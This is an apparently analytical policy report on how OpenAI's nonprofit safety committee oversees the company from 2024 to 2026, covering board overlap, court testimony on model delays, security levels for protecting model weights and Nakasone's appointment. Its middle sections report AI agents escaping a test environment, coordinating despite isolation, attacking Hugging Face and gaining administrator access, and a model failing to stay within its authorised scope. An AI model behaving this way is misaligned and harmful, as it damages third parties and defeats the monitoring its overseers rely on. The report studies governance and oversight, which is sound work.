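The committee learns most of what it knows from the managers it oversees. The overlap between the boards helps because Nakasone, D'Angelo, Seligman and, as an observer, Kolter see the same information as Group's directors. They can notice a commercial plan with safety consequences before anyone formally briefs the committee. But Group's directors also depend heavily on managers' reports.

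The committee would be more independent if it had its own staff who could investigate for themselves. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone dedicated to overseeing the for-profit, and the committee is made up entirely of part-time directors. Kolter confirmed in May 2026 that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. He was testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its original mission. The hires the nonprofit has announced work on grants and general operations, and as of June 2026 it was still looking for an executive director.

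Taylor was asked at the same trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He answered that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A charity does not need its own research laboratory to oversee a company, but Taylor's description is strange because the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

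The committee could get staff if the Foundation wanted. Under California's memorandum, Group must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. Employees on loan from Group would presumably go back to working for the managers they had been checking, so outside hires would be more independent. The Foundation plans to spend about $1 billion in 2026, so it could surely afford a few investigators.

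The committee's outside advice has the same weakness. Rob Joyce and John Carlin, the former officials OpenAI named as advisers to the committee in 2024, were consultants to the company. It is also unclear whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. Corporate groups often share a legal department, but this would be awkward if the committee and the company disagreed about what the memorandum requires.

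The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows what can go wrong. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand the significance. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about this or about earlier failures to contain the agents. A member with Christiano's background might well have seen the importance of such a report if he had received it.

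### Whether nonprofit control is illusory

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that he likened the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests.

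The best counterexample at the time was the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, which did impose a decision. But Altman's quick return partly supports Weissman, because it showed that a board can have the legal power to act and still be unable to make its decision last. The dismissal was a poor test of safety oversight, though, if WilmerHale was right that safety concerns did not cause it.

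Better evidence against him came in May 2026, when Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. The nonprofit has therefore used its power at least to that extent. Kolter also said there had been no pushback, so the committee has shown that it can delay a release when management doesn't object, which is easier than stopping one that management is determined to make.

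The coalition Not For Private Gain takes a position between Weissman's and OpenAI's. It considers the restructuring a loss for the public, but a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, which would have left the nonprofit as an ordinary minority shareholder with charitable programmes. In its September 2026 review, the coalition rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to require safeguards and halt releases, but "potentially noncompliant" on three other commitments: the mission-only rule, the independence of Group's directors and the nonprofit's resources. The rating on the mission-only rule rests largely on the Hugging Face attack, which is evidence of poor safety decisions but does not show the directors' motives.

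OpenAI's replies have been general. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, answering an earlier petition by critics, OpenAI (2025) said the legal arguments against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts". In *Built to benefit everyone*, its announcement of the restructuring, OpenAI claimed "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". That may be true, but it compares OpenAI with other AI companies and does not answer the complaint about overlapping boards. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the news site CalMatters asked for details of any safeguards for the Foundation's independence and got no response.

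The attorneys general defended the terms they had negotiated. Kathy Jennings of Delaware said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure OpenAI would prioritise safety, and he promised to keep "a close eye" on the company.

Both officials defended the committee's formal powers, while Weissman doubts that anyone will use them against the company's interests. To check this, Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require a written record, made at the time, of each of the committee's important safety decisions, showing that members considered only the mission.

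## What the committee is known to have done, 2024 to 2026

Without a record of that kind, outsiders have to piece together the committee's work from OpenAI's announcements, a few lines of court testimony and the complaints of people who have left the company. The best evidence that the committee has ever delayed a model is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter. OpenAI has said that the committee reviewed its o1 model in 2024 and that the committee would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack in 2026. The company announced the pauses and the cancelled launch of August and September 2026 as its own decisions.

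In each case, the committee imposed a decision only if it stopped something management was going to do. If it read a safety assessment and let a launch go ahead, it only reviewed management's decision. If managers ordered a pause themselves, they showed that they can be cautious, whatever the committee thought.

| Case | What happened | Named as deciding | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day review, September 2024 | OpenAI adopts the committee's recommendations | The board, on the committee's advice | OpenAI |
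| o1, September 2024 | Review of the safety assessment | The committee and the board, as reviewers | OpenAI |
| Two unnamed models, by May 2026 | Formal requests for delay | The committee | Its chair, in court |
| Other models, by May 2026 | Delays after the committee asked for more data | The committee, indirectly | Its chair, in court |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Investigation of the attack | OpenAI, with the committee overseeing | OpenAI |
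| Preparedness team, July 2026 | Work divided among other teams | OpenAI, which denies disbanding the team | The Financial Times |
| Astra, August 2026 | Pauses in testing and training | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No release | OpenAI | OpenAI, through the press |
| Outside assessors, November 2026 | Agreements with four organisations | OpenAI | OpenAI |

### The 90-day review and o1

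In September 2024, OpenAI adopted the recommendations from the committee's 90-day review, and Altman lost his seat on the committee as a result. He and members of his staff had served on it during the review, so outsiders hardly forced the change on management.

In its post announcing the changes, OpenAI wrote that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The company had launched a preview of o1 on 12 September, four days before the post. If the committee did its review before the launch, Altman was probably still a member and would have been reviewing his own staff's work on a launch he was responsible for. OpenAI mentioned no objection or condition in its sentence about the review.

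The committee has presumably looked at every major model since then, because company leadership is supposed to brief it on each one, but this does not reveal what it thought of any of them. Its opinion of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, would be especially interesting. Not For Private Gain reports that some critics accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing the model, which the company disputes. The release also raised doubts about whether OpenAI had followed its own Preparedness Framework. The committee ought to have checked this if it reviewed the launch.

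### Two formal requests for delay

Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model.

The delays over data may be a better sign of the committee's influence. Kolter's account implies that a launch waits for the committee's "final review", and that managers delay the launch until the committee has the data it asked for. If that is normal practice, the committee has something close to a right to approve launches, regardless of what the framework says.

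The two formal requests are harder to interpret. Kolter said "requested", whereas the 2025 memorandum with California lets the committee require a delay. He may well have been describing an order politely, and since he also said that nobody pushed back, the difference may never have mattered. The dates could matter more, because if both requests came before October 2025, the committee was using the older authority that it held "along with the full board", and the requests are little evidence of how OpenAI treats the committee under the new agreement. Not For Private Gain bases its rating of OpenAI as compliant on the halting power on the testimony, but acknowledges that it lacks details of when and why the committee acted.

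Kolter had a reason to make the committee sound active, since an idle one would have helped Musk's case. But he was under oath, and he claimed only two delays, fewer than he might have if he were exaggerating. His testimony is good evidence that the delays happened, but it does not establish how long they lasted or whether management still wanted to launch on the original date after hearing the committee's concerns.

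### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. Not For Private Gain summarises the published investigations. OpenAI had meant to isolate roughly 1,200 agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. They stole internal credentials from Hugging Face and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had already made the attack public. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

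OpenAI's staff had missed several chances to prevent it. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI has software that checks for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but the software did not run on these evaluations. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the committee had any part in these decisions.

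The committee's stated role began after the attack, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published a separate investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The committee could check management's account against this outside report.

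This was still an awkward investigation for the committee to oversee, because it needed to examine what the committee itself had known about the earlier escapes. If nobody had told the committee about them, it needed to find out why. But if it had known, its own response was part of the problem, and it would have had difficulty judging that response impartially.

Part-time directors could hardly have noticed a message board inside a test environment, but they could have asked which tests the monitoring software covered. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as internal use of its frontier models. It had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools. A simple list of what the monitors did and did not cover would have exposed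 the gap. Other companies also had serious failures, with models from Anthropic and Meta getting into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious, partly because so many agents worked together and because OpenAI had seen early signs of trouble.

### The Astra pauses and release

Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but it soon raised similar worries. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One way a model can reach that threshold is by devising and carrying out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal, according to the definition quoted in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its tighter security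 requirements.

On 18 August OpenAI described a broader slowdown:

- Straight after the Hugging Face incident, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet.
- It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.
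- A significant number of Astra workloads were also still paused, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. It used "we" throughout the announcement and did not mention the committee.

Managers who followed the Preparedness Framework would have paused work on Astra without instruction from the committee. Based on the published evidence, management decided to pause the work.

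The committee's role matters more in the decision to resume work than in the pauses. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first, so the company had to devise safeguards as it went. In 2024 OpenAI had promised that the committee would approve its safety framework. By the same logic, the committee should have approved these substitute rules before OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and, as AFP reported, began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Proof that the committee did so would be better evidence of its authority than the pauses.

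The committee meets too rarely to supervise this kind of work directly. Under OpenAI's August rules, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The committee can influence the work only beforehand, by insisting on rules like these and checking that staff follow them.

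Most of the experts in Muncaster's article welcomed the pause, but John Strand, who owns a security firm, argued that AI companies had been warning about the need for safeguards for more than a year without putting them in place, and that they could not be trusted to police themselves. He wanted "some type of meaningful oversight and accountability". The committee is supposed to provide some of that, but Strand would probably still call it self-policing because it belongs to OpenAI's own foundation.

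### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had chosen not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This looks like the kind of case the committee's halting power is meant for, because the reported fault was in the model's behaviour, not in the dangerous abilities that the Preparedness Framework's thresholds measure.

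But CBS News reported the decision as OpenAI's own choice. Managers may have made the decision alone, or they may have known that the committee would object. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, and he had publicly warned about models escaping human control. The timing alone is very weak evidence of a connection between his arrival and the decision.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

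The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the newspaper found that senior staff in other teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing.

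OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for each type of risk reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that different people handle different risks but dispute whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

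The committee needs to know who can describe a model's risks as a whole. The original article argued that no single team could still do this. If OpenAI's reply is right, Jain can, and the committee can question her. The change also came at a bad time, because the head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack. Management ordinarily decides how to organise staff, but the committee's remit includes OpenAI's safety "processes and practices", so it could reasonably have asked for an explanation.

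### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, explaining that these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

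Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The official reason for the dismissals, as the AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, summarises it, was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside collaboration on safety. Korbak and colleagues gave a more detailed account:

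- Korbak said that OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that he had tried to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said he had coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before he shared documents.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

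All three denied being the source of a story in The Information about supposed new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said nobody had raised it with them.

These accounts partly agree. Korbak and Balesni accept that they worked closely with outsiders but dispute that this broke any rule in force at the time. The letter is one side's version, but its claims are specific enough to check against OpenAI's records. The official reason, at least in thezvi's summary, is too general for an outsider to check.

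The letter asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping METR. It also asked the company not to go ahead with developments that would make frontier models harder to monitor, to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns, and to set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations. It asked OpenAI to circulate the letter widely among its staff, but did not ask it to reinstate the researchers.

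The request about monitoring is clearly within the committee's remit, since it concerns how OpenAI develops its models. The dismissals were personnel decisions, which management normally makes, but the committee had good reason to look into them. It was supposed to be overseeing the Hugging Face investigation, and two of the three dismissed employees had worked on it. If other employees concluded that being candid with outside investigators could get them fired, the committee would lose one of its few sources of information besides managers.

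OpenAI continued working with METR. Its November agreement with four outside assessors therefore partly met the request about auditors, although all three researchers considered the terms a retreat from what Altman had promised.

### The outside assessors

On 12 September Altman had pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company announced the first four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments, as thezvi and ITPro describe them, are narrower than the pledge suggested:

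- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey, and had also asked to analyse internal incidents.
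- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

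Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off during a test. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers might not learn what was left out.

The committee can require reports from management, so it could follow up a finding that Apollo was unable to publish, but only if assessors can bring their concerns to the committee directly. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include a section on oversight and dispute resolution. It would make sense for the committee to have a role there, because an assessor who disagrees with managers over access or redactions needs someone other than those managers to settle the dispute.

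thezvi notes that none of the assessors' four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For now that job belongs largely to the committee, which has no known investigators. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer to checking this, because it is to include information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

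Two days later, OpenAI published an account of how it manages frontier risk, which described safeguards for each stage of a model's life. Its researchers keep models in isolated environments during research, then test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use. After release, the company adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. These safeguards address many of July's failures. The document describes the committee's role too loosely to establish that the committee approved the safeguards or ordered any of them.

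### What silence can show

Nobody has publicly described a case in which OpenAI's managers insisted on a launch and the committee stopped them. One plausible reason is that the committee is weak and rarely objects to anything management really wants. Another is that managers take the committee so seriously that they fix problems before it has to object, as a company with a strict auditor corrects its accounts before the audit.

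Kolter's remark that nobody pushed back also fits both explanations. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respected the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers could easily accept. OpenAI's habit of writing "we" does not show which is right. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has an obvious reason to present a pause as its own prudent choice, and committee members who want managers to cooperate may be happy to let it take the credit.

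The committee may have real influence over launches but little over internal testing. The delays while it waited for data suggest that managers take its release reviews seriously, because a company that regarded the committee as a formality would have launched anyway. The Hugging Face attack suggests that staff did not expect the committee to ask hard questions about their internal tests. If they had, somebody would probably have made sure that the monitors were running and would have been slower to resume after the crash on 4 July.

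A little disclosure would be enough to test the claim that the committee is weak. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain, in its first annual report on its mission, when and how the committee had delayed models or required safeguards, what managers had told it before the Hugging Face attack, and whether it had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Even the dates of the two formal requests would help. If one came after October 2025 and held up a launch that managers had already approved, the claim would be much harder to defend.

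## The appointment as real security capacity

A former head of the NSA could make OpenAI safer even if the committee never blocked a launch, because most of the work of protecting a model happens long before its release. Security was also the main reason OpenAI gave for appointing Nakasone. The case that he added real protection has four premises:

1. Capable states want OpenAI's weights and technical secrets.
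2. In 2024, OpenAI's defences could not reliably keep them out.
3. Nakasone knows how such attackers work and how to stop them.
4. A part-time director can turn that knowledge into protection.

The argument that Nakasone's appointment gave OpenAI real security capacity depends on four claims. There is good evidence for three of them, which are that AI companies face a security threat, that their defences are limited, and that Nakasone has relevant experience. There is much less evidence for the fourth, that his experience changed how OpenAI protects its systems.

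### What a thief would gain

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids most of the cost of making it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the policy research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might work that out from the weights.

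Several public signs suggest that foreign states, particularly China, want such secrets. US authorities warned technology start-ups in 2024 that foreign adversaries had stepped up efforts to acquire sensitive data, according to a Financial Times report excerpted by OODA Loop. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* cites the US charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing the company's AI secrets. OpenAI said that hackers were already targeting AI models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*.

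None of this is a confirmed attempt by a state to steal OpenAI's weights, but the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no state has tried. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that the theft of a model's weights would do much harm. That June, Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, said her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. That is much harder to say about a model like Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, because whoever stole its weights could use it to attack other targets.

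### How hard the weights are to protect

RAND based its study on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing employees and launching an armed raid on a data centre. It then defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
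|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
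| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights that are not in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Part of the difficulty is commercial, because weights are safest on a network with no outside connection, but OpenAI has to run its models for customers over the internet.

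No appointment could therefore have made OpenAI safe in 2024 from a determined attack by a state with top-tier cyber capabilities. A good security adviser could help the company reach SL3 or SL4 and persuade it to start early on the parts of SL5 that take years, such as redesigning data centres.

The levels are expert judgments, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the first group is right, OpenAI mainly needed competent security engineers, and if the second is right, Nakasone could not have helped much against those states. His background is most valuable if defence against those states is possible but requires knowledge that ordinary companies lack.

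### OpenAI's defences in 2024

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told employees about the breach at a meeting that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024, three weeks after Nakasone's appointment, in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

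The executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they thought the hacker was acting privately, not for a foreign government. If they were right, the intrusion was less of a national security problem but a worse sign about the company's defences, since a private hacker would have had far fewer resources than a state. The FBI would have been better placed than the company to find out whether a state was involved.

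The intruder also took algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are unusually hard to protect. RAND noted in a later study on securing them that a company can keep weights in a few secure places, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A company could therefore secure its weights completely and still lose much of its technical lead through a chat forum.

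Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team, gave a more damning account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said the colleagues and leaders he first showed it to mostly found it helpful, and that he sent it to a couple of board members after a major security incident a few weeks later.

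Aschenbrenner said the board then apparently pressed management about security, and that human resources gave him an official warning for going to the board. He also said the HR representative told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, telling staff that he had leaked information. He said the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

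OpenAI denied this. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

It isn't clear which incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Times took it to be the messaging intrusion, but OpenAI told its staff about that intrusion in April 2023. Patel says Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI when Superalignment had just started, and the company announced that team in July. Unless he joined several months before the announcement, he was either describing a different incident or misremembering the order of events.

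Whatever the reason for his dismissal, his story is a good reason to have a security expert on the board. Directors without a security background would struggle to judge a memo claiming that foreign spies could steal the company's most valuable asset. A former NSA director could tell which claims were plausible and what to ask management next, but his expertise helps only if employees can bring concerns to him without being given a warning.

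Fortune (2024) reported a smaller problem with OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app, which had been storing users' conversations in a readable form until OpenAI had to patch it to encrypt them. That is an embarrassing mistake for a software company, but it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI protected its weights.

The second premise requires only that a capable state could probably have breached OpenAI's security. RAND thought no AI company could prevent that at the time, and in its May 2024 list of safety practices, OpenAI treated protection against states as something it still had to achieve. Matt Knight, then head of security, told the Times that OpenAI had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". That may well be true, and it is consistent with the premise. Nothing here shows that OpenAI was worse than its competitors.

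### Protection since 2024

When the committee finished its first review in September 2024, OpenAI said it would divide internal information more strictly so that fewer employees could see any given part of it, hire more people for its round-the-clock security teams, and keep investing in the security of its research and product systems. It was also considering a centre through which AI companies could share information about threats. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI gave no numbers or deadlines, so outsiders could not check whether it had carried them out.

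The Financial Times reported a much more visible tightening in July 2025. Several outlets summarised its report:

- OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection to the internet, a rule meant to protect the weights, according to The Decoder.
- Employees could discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues who had clearance for it, a practice the company called "information tenting". It had used this for its o1 model.
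- The company put fingerprint scanners in its offices and tightened entry to its data centres.
- It vetted staff more thoroughly, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) noted.

The report linked the changes to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident.

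Most of these measures would not have stopped distillation. A distiller only needs to send a model many questions and collect the answers, which it can do as a customer. Fingerprint scanners and offline computers protect against the theft of weights or designs. DeepSeek may still have made OpenAI's leaders take Chinese competitors more seriously in general.

By 2026 OpenAI had published a more specific list of controls in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights, monitors them continuously, logs access and requires approval from more than one party. It says it also limits which staff can use the interfaces to a model's parameters and how fast they can use them. Other listed controls include screening employees and contractors, watching for unusual activity inside the company and hiring outsiders to try to break in.

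Many of these measures appear in RAND's benchmark for SL3. OpenAI's list gives less evidence of SL4, where RAND no longer trusts software to enforce the most important protections. For example, OpenAI says it limits the rate of access to the parameters but does not say whether hardware enforces the limit. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch off a limit that exists only in software. OpenAI describes its list as incomplete, so it may have stronger, undisclosed controls. It does not claim to have reached any of RAND's levels.

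Industry practice may also be worse than companies' published policies suggest. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that did this would fall short even of SL2. The speaker did not name OpenAI and expected the practice to decline.

The Hugging Face attack gave outsiders a rare chance to compare OpenAI's written controls with what happened. In its framework, OpenAI says it runs models in isolated environments with "restricted egress by default", meaning they have little access to anything outside. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents in a test got out and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have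 triggered an earlier response.

The agents had administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems, which a thief looking for model weights would want, though the thief might not have been able to reach the weights from there. An isolation rule OpenAI relied on had failed, and the company was slow to notice. A foreign agency would have tried harder than the agents did to hide its activity.

Suppliers are another weak point. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, a company it used for web analytics, had taken the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers and developers. The intruder did not get into OpenAI's own systems. RAND lists suppliers that hold a company's information as one route for attackers. OpenAI can control these suppliers only through contracts and by giving them less data.

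OpenAI's security has probably improved a good deal since 2024, but attackers have improved too, and the models have become more valuable to steal. There is no public evidence that OpenAI could withstand a top-priority operation by China or Russia.

### What Nakasone knows

Nakasone is known partly for offensive operations, but he also spent much of his time at the NSA and Cyber Command on defence. Before the 2018 midterm elections, he set up a joint group from both organisations to counter Russian interference. On election day, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign. Offence and defence were closely connected in his work, as in this operation, which protected the election by disrupting an attacker.

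Under Nakasone, Cyber Command also began sending teams abroad, at the invitation of allied governments, to look for intruders in their networks. One team worked in Ukraine in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022. This work is probably the part of his record most relevant to OpenAI, because the teams worked in networks that the United States did not control and assumed that a foreign intelligence service might already be inside.

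Nakasone gained experience of working with companies by setting up the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, which shares with military suppliers what the agency learns about foreign hackers. He set up the AI Security Center in September 2023, a few months before he left. Its creation shows that he had recognised the theft of AI models as a problem before he joined OpenAI, but the center was too new to have achieved much under him.

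He also had to deal with leaks by insiders. When he took over the NSA in 2018, morale had suffered after a series of them, according to Fast Company Middle East. An AI company faces the same basic problem, because the people who do the most valuable work usually need access to its secrets. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

RAND's benchmarks support the idea that this sort of experience is useful. SL4 requires a security team with specific expertise in dealing with state attackers, including experience with intelligence agencies. But that requirement applies to the people who design and test defences every day. A director with the same expertise can help choose them and judge their work, but he can't replace them.

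Running a state agency is also different from protecting a company in several ways:

- The NSA can spy on foreign hackers to find out what they are planning, and Cyber Command can attack them. OpenAI may legally do neither.
- The NSA hires people with security clearances. OpenAI recruits researchers from all over the world, and under federal and Californian law it cannot turn people away because of their nationality, as The Star noted.
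- A classified network can do without a connection to the internet. OpenAI's customers need one to use its models.
- In an intelligence agency, secrecy usually takes priority over convenience. OpenAI's researchers need to try out ideas quickly, and they can leave for a competitor if security makes their work too tedious.

Even well-resourced intelligence agencies have failed to keep their secrets. RAND lists several US agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2020, while Nakasone led the NSA, Russian hackers spent months inside US government networks, which they had entered through a SolarWinds software update. A private security firm, FireEye, discovered them. The NSA was not responsible for most of the civilian networks involved and faces legal limits on what it can monitor inside the United States. The breach was therefore not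 simply the NSA's failure, but it shows that an agency can know an adversary well and still not detect its intrusions.

Nakasone's judgment about what states are willing to do is the part of his NSA experience that carries over best to OpenAI. A security team used to criminals may assume that nobody would spend two years placing an employee in the company, or tamper with a shipment of computer parts. Nakasone would know when precautions against such attacks are excessive and when they are not. His knowledge will slowly become dated now that he has left government, and none of his published experience concerns containing AI agents that attack from within.

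### From a decision to a working control

Limiting who can copy the weights is one of the most important protections, and it shows how far a director's influence reaches. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about it. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was in the low tens. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, unrealistic or not worth the drawbacks.

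Suppose that 300 people at OpenAI can copy the weights of its best model, and that Nakasone thinks 30 would be enough.

| Stage | Who does most of the work | What a director can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding every copy and everyone with access | Security staff | Ask for the numbers |
| Choosing a target | Security staff propose, and leadership decides | Challenge the proposal, or ask the committee to require a stricter one |
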